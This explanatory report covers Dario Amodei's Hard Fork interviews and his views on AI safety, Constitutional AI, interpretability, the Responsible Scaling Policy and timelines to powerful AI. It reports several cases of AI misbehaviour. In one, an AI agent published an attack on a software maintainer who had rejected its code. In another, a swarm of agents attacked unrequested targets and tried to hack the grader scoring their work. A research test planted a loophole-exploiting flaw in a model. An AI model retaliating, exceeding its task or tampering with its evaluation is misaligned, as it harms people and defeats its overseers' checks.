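# Hard Fork's interviews with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei

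## What are the Hard Fork interviews with Dario Amodei?

The Hard Fork interviews are two conversations that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, had with the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast. The Times released the first on 21 July 2023 and the second on 28 February 2025. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude, and its founders set it up as an "AI safety lab" because they believed the technology they were building could do great harm. The company had 160 employees at the time of the first interview, and soon after the second, Bloomberg Businessweek described it as a $61 billion start-up.

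### The show, the hosts and the guest

Hard Fork was a weekly talk show of about an hour. Roose, a Times technology columnist, wanted two hosts who knew each other well, and he brought in his friend Newton, a former reporter at The Verge who had founded the technology newsletter Platformer in 2020. Roose recalls in *Leaving The Times* that the paper turned down their first pitch, a three-host show about cryptocurrency, meme stocks and the metaverse. After the journalist Kara Swisher left her Times podcast, Roose and Newton took over its slot in October 2022. The show's name is a cryptocurrency term for a change of rules that splits a blockchain in two.

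OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of Hard Fork's launch, and the hosts soon devoted the show almost entirely to AI. Roose writes that they tried to keep it "a good hang", a conversation between two reporters who are friends and do not take themselves too seriously. The Amodei episodes are a different kind of evidence from his essays or Anthropic's policy papers, because what he says in conversation is usually looser than what he has had time to revise.

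Amodei trained as a physicist. At OpenAI he led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he left to make a model that people could trust more. He and his sister Daniela started Anthropic in 2021 with a group of colleagues who had also left OpenAI. They made it a public benefit corporation, believing that this legal form would let them pursue social responsibility as well as profit.

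Claude is the name of Anthropic's chatbot and of the models that run it. In 2023 the company's best-known idea about training Claude was Constitutional AI. Anthropic's researchers write a list of principles, called the constitution, and instruct the model to follow it. A second model then checks how well the first has followed it and corrects the first where necessary. The early constitution borrowed from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

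### Roose's weeks inside Anthropic and the 2023 interview

The first interview grew out of a newspaper assignment. Early in 2023 Roose had an alarming exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Anthropic afterwards invited him to its San Francisco headquarters while it prepared to release Claude 2. He spent several weeks there interviewing executives, talking to engineers and researchers, and sitting in on product meetings. He then wrote a long article for the Times, dated 11 July 2023.

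Roose (2023), in *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism*, says he had half expected a cheerful tour but found a staff more interested in scaring him. One employee told him that worry about AI regularly kept him awake. Another estimated a 20 percent chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said some colleagues expected systems as capable as a college-educated person in perhaps five to ten years. He also said the gloom was not deliberate, because people joined as sceptics about the long-term dangers and changed their minds when they saw how fast the models were improving. But Ben Mann, a co-founder, told Roose he was "not too concerned" and expected the technology to do far more good than harm.

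The episode came out ten days after Roose's article. It was the show's 39th and ran for 72 minutes, including a separate segment on *Deep Fake Love*, a Netflix reality series. The notes to Hard Fork's *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023) give its subject as anxiety about AI and the difficulty of building it safely, and they refer listeners to Roose's article. Roose had already questioned Amodei at length and had put to him in print the obvious charge of hypocrisy, that Anthropic was feeding a race it warned against.

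### Misuse and misalignment

Anthropic's employees feared both misuse and misalignment, and a reader who confuses the two will misunderstand much of what Amodei says about risk. Misuse is when people who want to do harm use AI to make it easier. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers did not intend, which can happen without a malicious user. A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse certain requests or by controlling who gets access to it, but neither measure does much about misalignment.

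On 20 February 2026 Hard Fork covered a small case of what looks like misalignment, interviewing Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, widely used free software for drawing charts. An AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step direction, had offered a code contribution to the project, and Shambaugh had rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him. If a person told the agent to retaliate, the attack would count as misuse instead, and it can be hard to tell from outside which happened. In the month of Amodei's first Hard Fork appearance, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported his warning at a Fortune conference about misalignment on a far larger scale.

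The standard example of misuse is biological weapons, and Anthropic faced this concern just before the second interview. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025, Amodei received a message that senior members of his safety team were worried about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release. They thought that without the right safeguards, somebody could use it to help create a bioweapon.

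### The 2025 interview

Amodei's return to the podcast, *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame*, came out in the last week of February 2025, the same week as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was episode 125 and ran for 67 minutes, with Amodei as the only guest. After the interview, the hosts closed with HatGPT, a regular feature in which they pulled recent technology stories out of a hat and discussed them.

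The new model and the AI Action Summit in Paris earlier that month were two occasions for the conversation. After the summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers, Anthropic had publicly asked for "greater focus and urgency". The notes to Hard Fork's *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025) also list the AI race with China and Amodei's hopes and fears for the next two years, a wider and more political agenda than in 2023. The episode's reading list still included Roose's 2023 article, along with "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei's essay on the good that AI might do.

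### Two interviews, and several that are not Hard Fork

Amodei appeared on the show twice, according to Roose's farewell post of June 2026. Roose also lists two interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI and three with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He wrote the post about two months before his last episode, but nothing suggests that Amodei appeared again in that time.

People often credit Hard Fork with things Amodei said elsewhere, mostly because he has also given long interviews to two other Times podcast hosts, Ezra Klein and Ross Douthat. Hard Fork's feed adds to the confusion because it sometimes ran an episode of another Times programme when the team took a week off. The episode list of The New York Times' *Hard Fork* has one from each of these hosts in spring 2026. Klein's guest on 27 March was Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, not Amodei, and Douthat's on 29 May was a writer on transport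 policy.

Anthropic was a frequent subject on the show. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who shapes Claude's character, was a guest in January 2026. In February and March, Roose and Newton devoted several segments to the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Amodei was part of that story but did not come on the show to discuss it. He had spoken at another Times event, the DealBook Summit, on 3 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that he talked there about the financial risk that some AI companies were taking.

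### How independent were the hosts?

Anthropic invited Roose to its offices in 2023, in the weeks before a product launch, when press coverage is useful to a company. He left somewhat sympathetic to Anthropic, writing that he had come to find its anxiety reassuring.

The article is also skeptical of Anthropic. Roose tested Claude and found it about as good as its competitors, with slightly stronger guardrails and a tendency to preach. He admitted he had "no clue" whether Constitutional AI worked, and he reported the suspicion that AI companies talk up the dangers of their products as marketing. He also wrote at some length about Anthropic's links with effective altruism, a movement that uses reasoning and data to work out how to do the most good. Those links included an investment of more than $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who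 was then awaiting trial for fraud. Anthropic was trying to distance itself from the movement, so it probably didn't welcome this coverage.

Newton's connection is more personal and began after the first interview. In January 2025, the month before the second, his boyfriend joined Anthropic as a software engineer. Platformer's *Ethics policy* gives the details. The boyfriend applied without Newton's involvement, and Anthropic did not know about the relationship while it was considering him. The boyfriend does not pass on confidential information or act as a source. The couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate, and Newton owns no individual stocks. They got engaged in February 2026.

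Newton has been open about this. Platformer's policy is to link to the disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, and it repeated the disclosure in the introduction to his interview with Boris Cherny, the creator of the programming tool Claude Code. He said on the podcast on 27 February 2026 that he had been disclosing the relationship "for the past year or so", according to the transcript of Hard Fork's *Is A.I. Eating the Labor Market?* (2026), which dates the practice to roughly the time of the second Amodei interview. The policy, last updated that same month, does not specify whether his fiancé holds Anthropic shares. This matters more now that the company is publicly traded. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to *The making of Anthropic*.

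In the same episode, Roose disclosed that his employer, the Times, was suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity over alleged copyright violations. He did not name Anthropic as a defendant, and OpenAI is its closest rival, so a suspicious listener could read the paper's interest as favouring Amodei. One could as easily argue that a publisher suing AI companies has reason to be hard on all of them. Newton's tie is more direct because it is to Amodei's own company. Disclosure lets listeners take that tie into account but does not remove it, and it applies only to the 2025 interview.

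### After Hard Fork

Roose announced in June 2026 that he was leaving the Times, and he and Newton gave up Hard Fork in August. Roose wrote that they wanted to start a company together and build something they would own. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show* that Roose and Newton each own half of the new company, Machine Gods Media, and that Platformer remains a separate business.

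Its first product is *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly programme about AI, with one episode for interviews and one for news and analysis. The hosts make it primarily as video for YouTube and also release it as a podcast. NPR, the American public radio network, distributes the programme, sells its advertising and plans to put it on the radio in early 2027. Newton said they chose NPR partly because Washington policymakers listen to it.

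The show began in October 2026. Roose and Newton call their approach "AI realism", meaning that they treat AI as neither a sure route to utopia nor a sure catastrophe. They have also said they will take warnings of catastrophic risk from AI company employees seriously, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). The first episode covered misbehaving AI agents and the government's response to them. For the second, they invited two safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired.

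## Why does Amodei build a technology he considers dangerous?

Amodei answered this question on the record twice outside the podcast in July 2023. Roose, one of the podcast's hosts, put it to him for the Times article of 11 July, ten days before the episode. Amodei raised it himself in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July, four days after the episode. He argued that other people will build powerful models whatever Anthropic does, that nobody can learn to make such models safe without having them to study, and that a careful company that keeps up with its leading competitors can pull them toward better practice.

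### The argument in July 2023

Amodei told Roose that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI systems, the only people left building them would be those who did whatever they wanted. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, applied the same idea to countries, telling senators that if the United States gave up the technology, its power would pass to adversaries who do not share American values.

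Anthropic's founders considered studying other companies' models, Roose reports, but decided that serious safety research needed frontier models, the most capable of their day. They would have to build these themselves, using hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of processors. Amodei also argued that the abilities that make a model dangerous can help make it safe. A model that understands language well can recognise that it is breaking one of its own rules, while a weaker model would carry on. "The danger and the solution to the danger are coupled with each other," he told Roose, and he used nearly the same words in the Senate.

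The third step depends on selling products. Amodei said that if Anthropic never shipped anything, it might solve all the safety problems while the public still used other companies' less safe models. He hoped for what the testimony calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. The testimony also lists benefits of AI, such as better cancer treatments and cheaper energy. Those are reasons for somebody to build AI, but they do not show that Anthropic should.

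Roose was only partly persuaded. He found the thought experiment less convincing than the rest because it sounded like the claim that only a good guy with a chatbot can stop a bad guy with one. It also depended on Anthropic's motives staying pure once the company began losing business because of safety. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told him that a developer who truly believed language models posed an existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Such critics could point to a newly leaked fund-raising document, which showed that Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

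Amodei replied that Anthropic competed mainly to do better safety research rather than to make money. By 2025 he conceded more, telling Bloomberg Businessweek, "You can't really fight the market head-on," after investors had put $14 billion into the company. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Amodei has consulted about his essays, said in the same profile that Anthropic deserved credit for good faith, but he was unsure that it changed much because it is hard to be safe while racing.

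### What would count against the argument

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 was one test of the claim that others will build the technology anyway. The company had a version of Claude before ChatGPT existed, but didn't release it because employees feared misuse. Amodei said in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that the delay lasted roughly six months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and the race began without Anthropic, so restraint by a single company seems to achieve little.

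If all the companies had held back, the outcome might have been different. In the same talk, Amodei said that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models. A group that small, under one government, could perhaps have agreed on limits, and Anthropic's entry made the group larger. Amodei had also helped make the technology hard to stop. At OpenAI he worked on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and this research did much to start the boom in large language models.

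Some important safety results have come from small models or from researchers outside the big companies, which weakens the claim that safety work needs frontier models. Amodei himself wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that academics can study many parts of how models work inside without huge computing resources. Other results came from Anthropic's own commercial models, whose internals outsiders could not have studied in the same way. So only some safety research needs frontier models, and it is hard to say how much.

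Amodei argues that a careful company can influence its rivals, and he cites as evidence Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the other companies all did the same within months. The timing fits his claim, but governments were also pushing companies to act on safety. Seven leading AI companies, including Anthropic, announced voluntary safety commitments through the White House on the day the 2023 interview came out, two months before Anthropic published its policy. His claim would look much weaker if Anthropic loosened its own rules to keep up with its rivals.

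### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI was Amodei's main example in 2023 of an ability that makes models both more dangerous and safer. One rule in Claude's early constitution read: "Choose the response that would be most unobjectionable if shared with children." Suppose a user asks how to keep a younger brother out of a bedroom, and the model's first draft suggests telling him that something lives in the wardrobe. Anthropic's engineers have the model use this rule to criticise the draft and rewrite it. The criticism is that the story would frighten a small child, and the second answer recommends a knocking rule and a regular time to play together. The engineers then train the model on the second answer, so that its later first drafts are more likely to resemble that answer.

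In a later stage, the model produces two answers to the same question and an AI judge picks the one that better fits the principle. Training then rewards the model for answers like the ones the judge picks, so people don't have to grade thousands of answers by hand. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had used the method to make Claude less likely to answer dangerous questions about biology. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the method also had a political advantage, because a company can go before Congress and state the principles it trained its model on.

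The weak point is the AI judge, because if it misreads a principle, training will teach the model the same mistake. And a model that behaves well on the questions its developers thought of may behave differently on others.

Anthropic still uses a constitution in late 2026, which has grown from an early list of rules into a long published document that explains the reasons behind them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites it as part of the company's work on AI risk. Debate has shifted to its content and scope. Participants in a podcast discussion published by Lawfare asked whether its values are too Western, whether Anthropic's commercial incentives conflict with its stated mission, and whether the approach can carry over to cybersecurity and military uses.

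### Mechanistic interpretability

Constitutional AI shapes a model's behaviour, while mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to find out why the model behaves as it does. That behaviour depends on billions of numbers produced by training, not on rules that someone wrote line by line. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who began the field, likes to say that such systems are grown more than they are built. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei said only that interpretability work might "someday" help with long-term risks.

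In his 2025 essay, Amodei describes what researchers had learned since. Most artificial neurons turned out to respond to a mix of unrelated ideas, not to one idea each as researchers had hoped. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. A mathematical technique called a sparse autoencoder can separate the mixture into "features", combinations of neurons that match an idea a person can recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be about 3 percent at most.

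Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic's team amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers then learned to trace "circuits", chains of features that show the steps the model takes to reach an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for "Dallas", then "Texas", then "Austin".

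Amodei acknowledges in his essay that none of this makes a model safe by itself. In one test, an Anthropic team planted a flaw in a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But people had designed this flaw, and one that arises in training could be harder to spot. Amodei wanted something like a brain scan that would reveal lying or power-seeking before a model is released. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027, though he would bet strongly on a full "MRI for AI" only within five to ten years.

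In September 2026 Amodei acknowledged that researchers still understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, as Olson (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. That is a serious admission by his own standard, because in his 2025 essay he had called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful and autonomous systems work.

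### Bioweapons and the Responsible Scaling Policy

In his testimony, Amodei sorted the dangers by how soon they might arrive. Bias and misinformation were already present. Within two to three years, people might misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. Autonomous systems that people could not control were further off and, at the extreme, might threaten humanity as a whole. He asked the senators to focus on the two-to-three-year risks.

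He based this on six months of work with biosecurity experts, who had studied whether a chatbot could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that nobody can learn from Google or a textbook. The models of 2023 could supply some, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply them all in two to three years if developers did nothing to prevent it. He described the study only in outline and offered senators the details in private, so outsiders had little to check.

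By the 2025 interview, Amodei expected the danger much sooner, and he warned about models due within three to six months. He explained the danger at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March, ten days after the episode. He said that a model that could talk an unskilled person through work that now takes a doctorate in virology would raise the number of people able to do damage this way from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. Anthropic's latest model could not yet do this, he said, but it was getting close, and the company might reach that point that year.

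That line is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. An ASL-2 model may give instructions for a biological weapon, but they are no more reliable or detailed than what a search engine would find. An ASL-3 model could significantly help somebody with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, an ASL-4 model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and an ASL-5 model could improve itself at an accelerating rate. When a model reaches ASL-3, Anthropic must protect it better against theft and against users who try to trick it into giving dangerous help. Until those defences are ready, the company must weaken the model, block some of its answers or keep it off the market.

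The policy depends on knowing which tier a model belongs to, but Amodei admitted in the same March talk that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. The policy's pre-release tests therefore can't fully establish a model's tier.

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet scare of February 2025 shows how such a judgement gets made. Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz when the concern came up. They worked on it in a hotel room with outside biosecurity consultants, and Amodei joined by video. The testers offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours to keep the release on schedule, but he told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful". Holding the release took some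 nerve because he was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round at the time, but the delay was short and the testers reached the conclusion the company wanted.

Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It adopted them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. This was about three months after the 2025 interview and a little under two years after the Senate testimony, so both warnings had been roughly right about the timing. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected successors to the company's o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biological weapons under its framework. A rival's similar assessment makes it less likely that Anthropic had invented the danger for publicity, though both companies gain when people think their models are powerful.

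In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its original promise to stop training a model if adequate safeguards were not ready. It reasoned that a pause by one company would achieve little while others went ahead, and committed instead to publishing regular risk reports. The change is the strongest evidence against the race to the top, since competition led the company that was supposed to set the example to change its own rules. It also follows naturally from what Amodei said in 2023 about people of good conscience leaving the field to others.

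### From "doomer" to slowing down

On Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast in July 2025, Amodei said he was very angry at people who say, "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He said his father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 percent to about 95 percent within three or four years. His point was that someone with that history does not want progress to wait. He also called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense."

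Fourteen months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he opened with the benefits of AI and mentioned his father's death again, then argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his estimate that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

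Amodei had not always treated slowing down as a doomer's idea. In his 2023 testimony, he said that strict safety tests might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". In his essay on interpretability, he suggested that democracies could use part of a lead over China to make AI safer, but he also wrote of progress in general, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." As late as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. The September essay is hardest to reconcile with this last position.

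*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises Amodei's two reasons for the change. The first is that AI systems across the industry, including at Anthropic, were getting better at building their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei still thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature. He writes that the models of that time could not deceive people or act as coherent agents, and that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

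If the models of 2023 could teach so little about alignment, as that comparison suggests, then Amodei's earlier argument that Anthropic needed to build them in order to study them is weaker. He could answer that Anthropic had to build those models to be able to study the present ones, which do misbehave in ways worth studying. But then the main reason to build models in 2023 was to keep up with competitors.

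Other companies had also become more willing to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), published six days before Amodei's essay, quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Within two days of the essay, leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). If rivals slow down together, Amodei's old objection is much weaker, because careful companies are no longer leaving the field to careless ones. But coordinating this is difficult. According to a statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Clark, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools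 to pace the whole frontier.

Critics who want more caution think Amodei has asked for too little. Olson called his warning much too weak. Ball focused on who checks AI companies. In his essay, Amodei supports placing outside evaluators inside the companies and concedes that in Anthropic's own long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball takes that as an admission that a report can be hundreds of pages long and still be incomplete.

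Critics on the other side suspect him of wanting rules that would hold back competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on, responded to his 2025 remarks by accusing him of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source", meaning rules that favour established companies over freely available models. Fortune reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge when Anthropic warned of a cyberattack carried out with AI. Both spoke before the September essay, but a general slowdown could raise the same suspicion because it would benefit companies already ahead. Amodei calls the claim that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie". The charge would be easier to dismiss if Anthropic bore some of the burden itself, and it has begun to. In a second part to the essay, published on 30 November, he revealed a training delay and called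 for guardrails on AI (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

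## When did Amodei expect powerful AI, and why did the Paris summit disappoint him?

In February 2025, Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. How urgently AI companies need to slow down depends on that timing, and he complained that the governments and companies at the Paris AI Action Summit had treated the matter with far too little urgency.

### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI). He set out his alternative in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay he published in October 2024. Powerful AI, as he defines it there, is a model probably similar in form to today's language models, with these properties:

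- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It can take a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where necessary, as a smart employee would.
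- It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developers can run millions of copies on the computers that trained it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A model that is better at math than every living mathematician but loses track of its task after a day's work would not meet this standard.

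Amodei expected the effects of such a system to take time. His essay is about the five to ten years after it arrives, when progress would still depend on things that intelligence cannot hurry. Cells grow at their own pace and clinical trials take years. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He compares the situation to an air force that is short of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help. He still thinks extra intelligence would speed up biology a great deal, since many discoveries waited for somebody to have the idea. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. His forecast would therefore be in doubt if no systems fit his description by the end of 2026, but not merely because most diseases remained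 uncured.

### The dates he gave

Amodei wrote in the essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it could also take much longer. Anthropic was firmer in its statement on the Paris summit four months later, saying that AI would have the abilities of such a country "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". At the end of that month, Amodei said on Hard Fork that people would look back in 2026 and 2027 and judge what leaders were saying at the time of the interview.

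Amodei's forecast has tended to sound more certain when other people repeat it. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator reminded him that he had said in Paris "we'd have" a model at the level of a Nobel laureate by 2026 or 2027, leaving out the "possibly". Amodei answered, according to the transcript in A Letter a Day, that he didn't think the date would turn out to be "that far off". That same month he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, and called it perhaps his most explicit yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief" in the same timescale. Amodei himself recalled in February 2026 that he had said in the 2024 essay that powerful AI would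 come "in 2026, maybe 2027", which is much more definite than what he wrote.

He made that remark to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, where he also gave his fullest set of probabilities. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent, with much of the remaining doubt coming from outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take only one to two years, or perhaps one to three. Later in the conversation he raised the ten-year figure to 95 or 99 percent, so all of these numbers are best read as rough. Taken literally, 90 percent by 2036 is a weaker claim than "almost certainly" by 2030, but he also told Patel he had "very high conviction" that it would happen within a few years.

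In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, about a year later than the near end of the range in the Paris statement. But "likely" is stronger than the Paris statement's "possibly", so he had become more confident of a slightly later date.

### Why he trusts the trend

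Amodei's forecast extrapolates from the scaling laws he had worked on at OpenAI. He told a Council on Foreign Relations audience in March 2025 that the gains from scaling appear in all kinds of mental work, even when the algorithms are fairly simple. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that models had been at the level of a high-school student, then an undergraduate a year later, and were now starting to reach PhD level. Continuing that sequence for two or three more steps gives a date near his.

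He has held the view since 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever techniques matter little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that developers can keep pushing toward, and some technical care to keep the process stable. He told Patel that he had seen little since to contradict it. Developers first train a model to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards success. Both stages bring regular gains. On mathematics contests, for example, each doubling of the reinforcement learning adds roughly the same improvement.

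A claim about "most relevant fields" depends most on breadth. GPT-1, which Amodei recalls as having learned largely from fan fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as spotting how house sizes and prices were related in a list of numbers. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way, from contest mathematics to code and then to office work in general.

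A smooth trend line can track AI progress accurately and still mislead people about what the resulting systems can do. For example, Amodei predicted on Patel's show in 2023 that within three years it would be hard to tell a model from a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true, but he had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not. He still paid people to pick the best clips from a transcript, a job that involves only text. Models did it at about seven out of ten and, unlike an employee, did not improve over six months of working with him.

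Amodei answered that a model can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that a coding model learns a company's software this way. He thought this and ordinary training might be enough for powerful AI, and that models had a good chance of properly learning on the job within a year or two. Patel suspected that coding was a special case, since nearly everything a programmer needs to know is in the code. He also cited a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20 percent less done. Amodei said the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous. He put the speed-up at perhaps 15 to 20 percent, compared with about 5 percent six months before, which is a real gain but a modest one for a company expecting powerful AI so soon.

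Patel also asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if Amodei believed his own dates. Amodei replied that customers take time to adopt even very good tools, and that a company has to order data centres a year or two ahead. He said that if he bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing for 2027 and revenue was $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. The answer is reasonable, so Anthropic's spending is weak evidence of how sincerely he holds the forecast.

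Others doubt the source more than the argument. In March 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave Politico much the same date, late 2026 or early 2027. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) linked to the interview on his blog and wrote that he tends to ignore such statements from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy. He made a partial exception for Clark because of the quality of Clark's newsletter.

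### The Paris summit

The Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 was the third in a series that the British government had begun at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Bletchley summit focused on safety. Ministers discussed the harm that the most capable models might do if they were misused or got out of control, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm. France, which chaired the Paris meeting with India, called it an "action" summit and widened the agenda to jobs, culture, investment and public-interest uses of AI. Around 60 governments and organisations signed the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

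The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned Europe against heavy regulation. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Amodei's objections to the event were fairly close to Britain's.

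Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and named three subjects that should lead the next one: keeping democracies ahead in AI, security, and the labour market. On security, it wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans and to have outside evaluators help measure the danger from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI acting on its own. On the labour market, Anthropic had just begun publishing an index of how people use Claude at work, and it asked governments to use their far larger resources for similar monitoring and eventually to ensure that everyone shares in the gains.

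Amodei was blunter on Hard Fork, in a passage the blogger Manton Reece quoted on his site. He advised public officials and company leaders to be careful what they said, and admitted that much of his own thinking came from not wanting to look like a fool in retrospect. He then said, "I think at that conference, some people are going to look like fools." He also warned that models due within three to six months might help people make weapons, so his own credibility was at stake as well as theirs.

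The organisers had good reasons for the wider agenda. Most of the governments in Paris had no company able to build a frontier model, so they had more reason to ask whether their citizens would get to use the technology and how it would affect jobs and electricity supply. Biased software and faked images were already harming people, whereas the catastrophes that ministers had discussed at Bletchley had not happened. Work on those dangers was also going on elsewhere, and nearly 100 experts had published a scientific report on them before the summit. Europe also had money to announce. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges*, The Decoder mentioned the European Commission's new €200 billion investment programme alongside his complaint, and took him to mean that even this might not match the pace of AI.

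Employment was on both lists, so the disagreement was about speed. A government that expected gradual change over ten or twenty years could reasonably devote a summit to access and investment. If Amodei's dates were right, governments had perhaps one more summit before the "country of geniuses" appeared.

### The forecast in December 2026

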